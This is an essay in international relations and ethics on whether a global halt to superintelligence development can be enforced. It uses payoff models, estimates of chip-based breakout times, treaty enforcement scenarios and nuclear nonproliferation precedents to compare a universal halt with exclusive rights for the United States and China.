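*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes a similar argument. A missile mainly harms the enemy, but a superintelligence that escaped control would also harm its developer. A government that fears this enough can support a moratorium out of self-interest alone.

The essay summarises the mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). A state scores 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and 0 if its rival does so and takes everything. Both states lose C if the superintelligence is uncontrolled. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses takes full precautions and has no such risk. For two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires,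 the formulas give these results.

| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) | What a state prefers |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | To race, whatever its rival does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | To do what its rival does |
| Above about 8.9 | To pause, even if its rival races |

The last row depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". In the model, states that pause still compete to build superintelligence, but with perfect safety, and even a state that pauses alone has an 18 per cent chance of winning. If pausing meant stopping development, the result would strongly favour a halt, because neither side would need to trust the other.

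Under an actual halt, a state that stops can't win. If it stops alone, it gives up its chance of victory and still faces the 15 per cent risk from its rival. However large C is, building is then the better reply to a rival who builds, unless two builders would be more dangerous than one. If today's balance is worth 0.5, a state will stop alongside its rival only when

0.85 − 0.15 × C < 0.5, so C > 2.3

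The corrected model still shows that a halt can be in a state's own interest, but it no longer shows that fear alone could make trust unnecessary.

The trailing state is also harder to persuade. If one state has a modest lead, enough for a 73 per cent chance of winning when both act alike, it will join a pause once C exceeds 0.4, but its rival will join only once C exceeds 2.8.

Roussel and colleagues think C is rising in people's minds. They cite 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries. None of this measures how the American and Chinese leaders rank catastrophe against defeat. Roussel and colleagues concede that current investment suggests the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent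 a moratorium even if those powers changed their minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on persuasion. In the online supplement to their book, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government would build superintelligence if it understood that this was suicide. They admit that a state might take the gamble if it believed it had a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. By the formula above, a government that believed those odds would keep to a halt only if it scored extinction below −90. Compliance would be easy if leaders were as nearly certain as Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, but many AI researchers are not.

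### Breakout time

A government that signs a halt in good faith may later change its mind or be replaced. How much this matters depends on its breakout time, which is how long it would need to build what the treaty forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, limited the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

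Chips are the equivalent of that stock. Suppose training a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, though nobody knows the real figure. If H100 chips run at half their top speed, training would take the following times.

| H100s that the state can use | Time to train the system |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 8 months |
| 1 million | 3 weeks |

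Under the MIRI draft, the stock could keep growing. Each doubling halves these times, and better training methods shorten them further. Existing AI models could also shorten them by helping with the research, an advantage that a state with half a bomb's worth of uranium does not have.

Other states need to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out before the training run ends. Under the draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. These steps could easily take a week, a third of the breakout time of a state with a million chips. Sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect.

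Governments could gain time to respond to a violation by limiting the number of chips in each country or by adopting chips that can't train frontier models. They could also agree in advance on how to respond to each kind of violation. Without these measures, force might be the only response quick enough to stop a state that already has a large stock of chips.

### From a complaint to an attack

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a dispute would begin with the questions just described. Any member could raise a concern about another. If the answer did not satisfy the member that asked, it could ask the treaty's Executive Council to help settle the matter. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These could go as far as disrupting the state's AI project, by force as a last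 resort.

Treaty members would use export controls from the start to deny other states AI chips and the equipment for making them, and would work to stop smuggling. If a holdout still tried to build superintelligence, members could move on to diplomatic pressure, visa bans, economic sanctions and finally disruption.

How well this would work depends mostly on who refuses.

| State that refuses | What others could deny it | Danger of using force |
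|---|---|---|
| One with few chips and no nuclear weapons | Chips, remote computing, trade | Lowest, but still war |
| A nuclear power with few chips, such as Russia | The same | High, though denying it chips might be enough |
| China | Foreign chips and chipmaking machines, but not its own factories' output | Very high |
| The United States | Taiwanese chips, Dutch chipmaking machines, Chinese rare earths | Very high |

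Denying chips is the most promising measure against most countries, because so few companies make them. It would do little in the short run against a state that already had a large stock. The United States would be the hardest to pressure, since Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend on it for their defence and would be reluctant to cut it off.

Another weakness of the council is that the United States and China could each presumably block a finding against itself, just as each can veto an inspection. The formal procedure could therefore discipline third countries but not the two states most able to build superintelligence. Each of those two would instead be restrained by knowing that the other would start building again, or do something worse.

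Katzke and Futerman think this fear might be enough to enforce a treaty, because an arms race would be so dangerous to both sides. That is plausible if both governments see the situation as a trust dilemma. But the fear would not restrain a government that sees it differently, which is the kind of government a treaty most needs to deter.

### Could anyone use force against a nuclear power?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that war might be necessary, and want governments to make the threat unmistakable so that they never have to carry it out. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

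They also point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. For a halt, it matters more that North Korea built them. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite sanctions and threats. A halt on AI would fail once a state built a banned system, even if the state never used it.

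Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other over an activity that looked harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks would work. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

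A rough calculation shows how much the decision to strike would depend on intelligence. Suppose a strike on a nuclear power's data centres has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and the strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, the strike reduces extinction risk by five percentage points. If the attacker is only 50 per cent sure the project exists, the reduction is 2.5 points. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than nuclear war might still attack, but a government that put the extinction risk from the project at 1 per cent would almost certainly not.

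Analysts would also find it harder to judge the danger of an AI system than to count missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of what AI systems can do as imprecise and often wrong. A government might strike a data centre that was only running chatbots, or wait for proof until it was too late. A secret copy of the model's weights could also survive the strike, in which case the strike would only delay development.

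An exclusive regime would face the same problem whenever a nuclear power refused to be excluded. A regime that licensed both the United States and China would avoid the two most dangerous confrontations by giving both what they wanted. It would still have to threaten Russia, India and other nuclear powers, though denying them chips might be enough.

### What three weapons bans suggest

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that handled the treaty's paperwork, expanded its own weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek,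 a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty gave them no way to check that belief, which in a trust dilemma is enough to start a race.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has inspectors and a better record. Nearly every country has joined, and by 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 but did not declare everything, and international investigators found that its forces later attacked people with sarin and chlorine. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites in 2018. That same year, Britain accused Russia, which has nuclear weapons, of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury, and Western governments responded more mildly, by expelling Russian diplomats and imposing sanctions.

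Most states could agree to a global halt without binding the leading AI powers, as happened with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt that treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

These cases are only a rough guide to AI. Great powers gave up chemical weapons partly because they had better weapons, whereas many officials expect superintelligence to be the best weapon of all. But an uncontrolled superintelligence might threaten its owner's survival, which a secret chemical stockpile does not. The bans still suggest that inspections are worth having even when some states cheat, and that a halt without the leading builders would be largely symbolic.

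### Where governments stand in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt. President Trump opposes international regulation and intends to keep the American lead. Officials who expect to win the race have less reason to stop, as in the example above, where racing was worth 7.2.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on development.

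US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, but warned against illusions about their differences. VOA has also reported that the two leaders agreed on human control of military AI. Such cooperation could build some of the trust that a halt would need, but neither country has given up its right to build any AI system.

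Other proposals are easy to mistake for support for a halt.

| Who | What they want | Would it halt frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| The 32 states behind the September call at the UN | Testing, and perhaps a new institution to act at agreed thresholds | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Slower development under supervision, or "pacing" | Only if companies could not meet the conditions for continuing |
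| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A law that permanently bans superintelligence | Not below superintelligence, unless the ban set an earlier limit |
| Representative Yassamin Ansari | An urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Yes, if other countries joined |

China's intentions may be less of an obstacle than Americans often assume. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public signs that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is Alibaba's rather than the government's, but Beijing has not stopped it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States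 already is.

The Sanders–Casar bill could reassure China on that point, since a government that outlaws superintelligence at home is giving something up. But a president who wants to stay ahead would probably veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. If the bill passed and China carried on, the United States would be in the worst position in both payoff tables.

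Congress could reduce that danger by making the ban take effect only once China had adopted the same one. Katzke and Futerman describe such conditional promises as one way out of a trust dilemma, but they add that no realistic promise is strong enough by itself when a state's survival is at stake. Each government would therefore still want to send inspectors.

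## If a global halt is hard to enforce, does that justify unequal rights?

Inspectors could probably detect large violations of a halt during its first few years, but the United States and China have not offered to stop, and nobody could safely force them to. That suggests an argument for letting those two states build while barring everyone else. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, which is the argument's first premise, but he does not draw the full conclusion.

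1. Nobody can enforce a universal halt.
2. A halt that nobody can enforce is not a real alternative.
3. An exclusive regime need only do better than the real alternatives.
4. The only other alternative is an uncontrolled race, and the exclusive regime is better than that.
5. The exclusive regime is therefore justified, even though it gives some states rights that it denies to others.

The opening premise treats enforcement as all or nothing. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it today, though they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They think states lack the political will to adopt it, which is a different obstacle from lacking the technical means to enforce it.

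Step 2 goes too far, because an agreement can last without an enforcer if each side would rather keep it than break it. A halt that might fail also has some value, though less than one that is certain to hold. Step 3 is sound as a test of legitimacy and close to Buchanan and Keohane's own rule, but comparison with even an impossible halt can show how much the excluded states lose.

Step 4 is false because states have other options. They could set up a single project that answers to all of them, agree to a short halt, or license a few builders on condition that they stop at a stated level of danger. Ruling out a permanent halt doesn't show which of these is best.

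The conclusion also assumes that the exclusive regime can be enforced. Anyone who rejects a halt because hidden chips are hard to find has to explain how inspectors would find them under an exclusive regime.

### The work each regime has to do

| Task | Universal halt | Exclusive regime |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | In every country | In every country, while the licensed builders keep buying more |
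| Restraining the strongest states | They must stop building and admit inspectors | Only as far as their licences set conditions |
| Restraining the excluded states | Needed, while the leaders also stop | Needed, while the leaders pull further ahead |
| Protecting trained models from theft | Existing models | Existing models and every better one that follows |
| Limiting research | Everywhere, including the leading laboratories | Outside the licensed laboratories, whose discoveries must not leak |
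| Punishing holdouts | Any state, perhaps including the United States or China | Any excluded state, including nuclear powers such as Russia and India |

Both regimes need most of the same enforcement work. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium, but their plan still needs governments to monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and check that obsolete chips are out of use. A halt also has to restrain the states that are behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

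The greatest difficulty with a halt is that it requires the leading states to stop building. An exclusive regime avoids this difficulty entirely if it lets them build without conditions. If it requires them to take precautions, part of the difficulty returns, because someone has to check that they comply.

Only an exclusive regime requires states to obey a ban while others are allowed to build. That ban could get harder to enforce every year, because an excluded state would fall further behind and have more reason to cheat, and cheating would also get easier. The licensed laboratories would keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, and any method that leaked would help a secret project do the same. Thieves would also have better models to steal. Under a halt, the best model in the world would be an old one that companies were already selling to the public.

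The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* suggests that the treaty may be unique in generally prohibiting the spread of a weapon while accepting that some states have it. Its record is better than one might expect. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 20 states with nuclear weapons within a decade, but Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, counts nine, only one more than in the 1980s.

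Unequal rights have made the nuclear nonproliferation treaty harder to enforce. Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, describes a review conference at which the nuclear powers asked for stronger inspections and the non-aligned states refused, because the burden would have fallen mostly on states without the bomb. She points out that even states with no interest in a bomb complain about unfairness. This counts against the view, which she attributes to conservative critics, that states decide whether to build a bomb for security reasons and use fairness as a pretext, although the small number of nuclear states fits that view. States that don't want a bomb can also weaken a treaty just by voting against stronger inspections.

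States barred from building frontier AI would probably be less patient than states barred from building nuclear weapons have been. A simple atomic bomb deters an attack even from a state with far more advanced bombs, but an old AI model may be of little use against a much better one. Many states also gave up the bomb because the United States promised to defend them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a promise by the builders to give other states access to their systems and protection from them, and the excluded states would have to believe it.

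### Applying the same discount to both

In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent under an exclusive regime, 1 per cent under a halt that holds and 20 per cent under a halt that breaks. A halt therefore needed at least a 53 per cent chance of holding to be the safer choice. But the 10 per cent risk applies only if the excluded states obey and the licensed states keep up their precautions.

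Suppose there is only a 60 per cent chance of that, and that a collapse would carry the same 20 per cent risk as a broken halt. The overall risk under the exclusive regime is then

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

If p is the chance that the halt holds, the halt is safer when

p × 1% + (1 − p) × 20% < 14%, so p > 6/19, or about 32%

| Chance that the exclusive regime holds | Its overall risk | The halt is safer if its chance of holding exceeds |
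|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 80% | 12% | 42% |
| 60% | 14% | 32% |
| 40% | 16% | 21% |

With these figures, the halt always needs to be a little over half as likely to hold as the exclusive regime. That has a surprising consequence for the tasks the two regimes share. Let s be the chance that inspectors manage the shared tasks, a the chance that the leaders would keep to a halt, and b the chance that the excluded states would keep to an exclusive regime. If these are independent, the halt holds with probability s × a and the exclusive regime with probability s × b. The halt is safer when

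(s × a)/(s × b) > 53%, so a/b > 53%

The difficulty of the work that both regimes require does not affect the comparison. If the excluded states had an 80 per cent chance of complying, the leaders would need a 42 per cent chance of complying, whether inspectors were good or bad at finding hidden chips. Poor chip tracking makes the world more dangerous under either regime, but it is no reason to prefer the exclusive one.

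Enforcing the two regimes is not quite the same work, since only a halt requires inspectors to check that the largest data centres are not training frontier models. The two regimes' failures may also differ in how dangerous they are. If unused chips and ideas raised the risk from a broken halt to 30 per cent, the halt would need a 55 per cent chance of holding instead of 32. If instead a collapsed exclusive regime carried the 30 per cent risk, because advanced models had been stolen and spread, the halt would need only an 11 per cent chance. If even a successful halt carried a 7 per cent risk, because of the danger of building after it ends, the requirement would rise from 32 to 46 per cent. It would be 77 per cent if we also ignored the chance that the exclusive regime fails.

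The main objection specific to a halt, then, is that the leading states are unwilling to keep it. These states would also benefit if everyone gave up on it.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) imagines a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return their child unless they pay him, and that they should therefore pay him. Both premises are true, and a friend of the family could offer the same argument as good advice. But the kidnapper should be ashamed to use it, because he himself makes the second premise true.

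Cohen was criticizing the case for a 1988 tax cut, in which the British government lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. The cut's defenders claimed that talented people would work harder and the poor would gain as a result. Cohen did not dispute this. He imagined a talented rich person making the argument to a poor person, who could ask why the rich person would work less at 60 per cent. Cohen calls this the interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes if it could still justify the policy when any member of society put it to any other. A policy that is needed only because some people will behave in a way they cannot justify may still be justified, but it lacks what Cohen calls a comprehensive justification.

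The case for exclusive rights has the same form: dangerous AI is safer in few hands, and the leading states will not stop building it, so the other states should not start. A Kenyan professor could give this advice to the Kenyan government without embarrassment, but an American or Chinese president who gave it would have to explain why his own country won't stop. He could not answer that a halt is unenforceable, because his own refusal to stop and to admit inspectors is much of the reason it can't be enforced.

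The comparison with a kidnapper is unfair in one respect. A kidnapper can release the child, but neither the United States nor China can bring about a halt alone. Each can truthfully say that the other might carry on. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has explained his own part in the race this way, saying that it would happen even without him. The excuse may be good for any one builder, but it can't excuse all of them together, because each is pointing to what the others do.

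A leading state could offer to stop if its rival did, and to open its laboratories to inspectors on the same terms. If the rival refused, the leading state could fairly tell smaller states that it was no longer responsible for the failure of the halt. Neither government has made such an offer.

A leader might instead answer that their state won't stop because AI will cure diseases and its engineers know how to build it safely. If that is true, it justifies the building, and the argument passes Cohen's test. But the argument then doesn't depend on whether a halt can be enforced, and the leader has to persuade the people who would share the risk.

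This argument leaves open what a small state should do if a leading state refuses to halt anyway. Cohen accepts that parents are often right to pay a kidnapper, because so much is at stake. Crooked Timber's *Justice for We but Not for Me* (2009), a commentary on his later work, adds that even a general policy of paying might be prudent, though this would not make the ransom just. Similarly, a state that cannot influence the leading states and expects an exclusive regime to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 14 per cent has a good reason to join. A policy can also be worth adopting without a comprehensive justification. Cohen notes that laws to reduce crime lack one, since nobody would need them if people behaved well.

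This reply justifies the small state's decision to sign, but it does not entitle the leaders to its signature. The state can still ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to medicines or a vote on safety rules. The reply also does not justify making the arrangement permanent. An election or a frightening accident can end a government's refusal to stop, and barring other states for decades would mean assuming that the refusal will last that long.

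Cohen also mentions that paying kidnappers may encourage more kidnapping. Similarly, a treaty that gives the sole right to build frontier AI to the states that refused to stop rewards them for refusing. Small states could reduce that reward by agreeing only to a short ban.

### Nye's defence of nuclear inequality

Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, thought that unequal rights to a dangerous technology could be morally acceptable. He defended the NPT on these grounds for decades and restated the case in the Taipei Times (2005). It would be best, he wrote, if nobody had invented the bomb. But some states already have it, and if all agreed to disarm, some might cheat, most likely secretive authoritarian ones. Countries that reasoned impartially and cared about consequences could therefore accept that some had the bomb and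 others did not, on four conditions. The holders must

- keep the weapons only for self-defence;
- take special steps to make their use less likely;
- use them to help preserve every state's independence, not to build empires; and
- reduce their arsenals as political conditions allow.

He also argued that North Korea cannot treat the bomb as purely its own business, because it also endangers people elsewhere, who are entitled to reject that risk. More nuclear states would mean more accidents, more crises and more chances for terrorists to steal a weapon.

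Some of this carries over easily to AI, since more builders would probably mean more leaks and more misuse. Gary Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, supports Nye's side by rebutting the complaint of "nuclear apartheid", which holds that if one country may have the bomb, so may any other. He argues that societies restrict dangerous things all the time, that one state's wrong does not permit others to commit it, and that a country may be worse off with the weapon than without it. He thinks the right response to an unjust world order is to treat poorer countries more fairly, not to build more bombs.

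These replies work against a state that demands its own frontier programme, but not against one that asks the leading states to stop as well. Bass himself holds that much of the case against new nuclear powers also implies that existing ones must move towards disarmament.

Nye's starting point is harder to apply to AI. He defended inequality in a world that already had the bomb, but superintelligence does not exist yet, so in his terms the world is closer to 1939 than to 2005. He imagined states in 1939 debating whether the United States should invent the bomb, and thought they might have said that all should have it or none. But if they had known that Hitler would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt's decision to build it first. People usually argue for an American lead in AI on the same grounds. The actual history gives reason for caution about that argument, because Allied investigators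 concluded in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the American project continued anyway.

His conditions fit AI badly too. A state can keep a nuclear weapon for decades and never use it, so it makes sense to allow possession and discourage use. With superintelligence, much of the danger comes from building and running the system, and companies build AI in order to use it. The duty to reduce arsenals also has no clear counterpart for builders who are licensed to make their systems more powerful every year.

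The argument about risk to third parties may also count against the builders. If Kenya's people are entitled to reject a danger from North Korea, they are also entitled to reject one from the United States. Nye could reply that the spread of nuclear weapons adds to the risk, whereas the existing holders have kept theirs under control for decades. No one yet has such a record with superintelligence. If most of the risk comes from training methods that every developer shares, the licensed builders would create most of it on their own.

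Nye's critics doubt that the argument works even for nuclear weapons. Joan Rohlfing's *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that his conditions for just deterrence rest on flawed assumptions about the weapons and the risks built into deterrence. Tannenwald accepts that a treaty can treat states unequally if it has a principled basis for doing so. The NPT's basis was a bargain in which most states gave up the bomb and the five nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament. But inspectors check only the first promise, and in 2005 the five would not acknowledge disarmament steps they had accepted in 2000. She concludes that states without the bomb now see the treaty as preserving the status quo it was meant to change.

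France made a similar complaint about the draft treaty, even though it had nuclear weapons and stood to benefit. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes France's objection that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest".

### Exclusive rights with a duty to stop

An AI treaty might avoid this by stating the leading states' obligations as a rule that inspectors can check. Those few states could keep building for now, but would have to stop when their systems reached a level of danger specified in the treaty. Leading states that refuse to stop today might agree to this, and other states would get more than a promise to act in good faith.

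The treaty would have to define the level. Amodei wants American law to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its successors without human help. Full recursive self-improvement might serve as the level, because inspectors inside a laboratory could see how much of the research people still did. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development was impossible, but this is much weaker because it leaves the decision to the builder.

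Suppose that 2 of the 10 percentage points of risk under a working exclusive regime arise before the danger level and 8 after it. A duty to stop at that level would avoid those 8 points. The regime would still have a 60 per cent chance of holding.

| Chance that the builders stop at the danger level | Risk if the regime holds | Overall risk | An immediate halt is safer if its chance of holding exceeds |
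|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 6% | 11.6% | 44% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 54% |

Exclusive rights are a much stronger alternative to a halt if the builders will probably honour their duty. But anyone who defends exclusive rights by arguing that the leaders can't be stopped has to use the top row, because if the leaders can be stopped at the danger level, it is hard to see why a halt must be unenforceable now.

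A later halt would be harder to enforce, and governments closer to a decisive advantage over their rivals might be more willing to carry on. They might instead be more willing to stop because the danger would be clearer by then, especially after a serious accident. Inspectors would still need to be in the laboratories from the first day, because a builder could cross the line within weeks. The leading states would therefore have to accept most of a halt's inspections immediately, even though they could keep building for the time being.

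If builders hold a permanent licence that a council can revoke, those who want to stop them have to win a vote, and the builders may have a veto. The treaty could instead grant six-month permits that lapse unless both the inspectors and a majority of the excluded states agree to renew them, so that disagreement would stop the work. A builder could still ignore an expired permit, as it could ignore a halt, but it could not claim to be acting within the rules.

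Punishing a builder that kept building would be difficult. Under treaty law, a serious breach can free the other parties from their promises, but that would invite more states to build, and most could not do so anyway. Fines would hardly deter a government that expected to dominate the world. The other licensed builder would again be the main restraint.

States could also begin with a halt and keep limited building as the fallback, because they can resume building after a halt but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. If a collapsed halt gave sole rights to the United States and China, however, each would have a reason to let it collapse. A treaty could remove that reason by handing frontier work to a joint project under all the members instead. This would work only if both countries then gave up their national programmes, which is the same self-restraint that the halt required.
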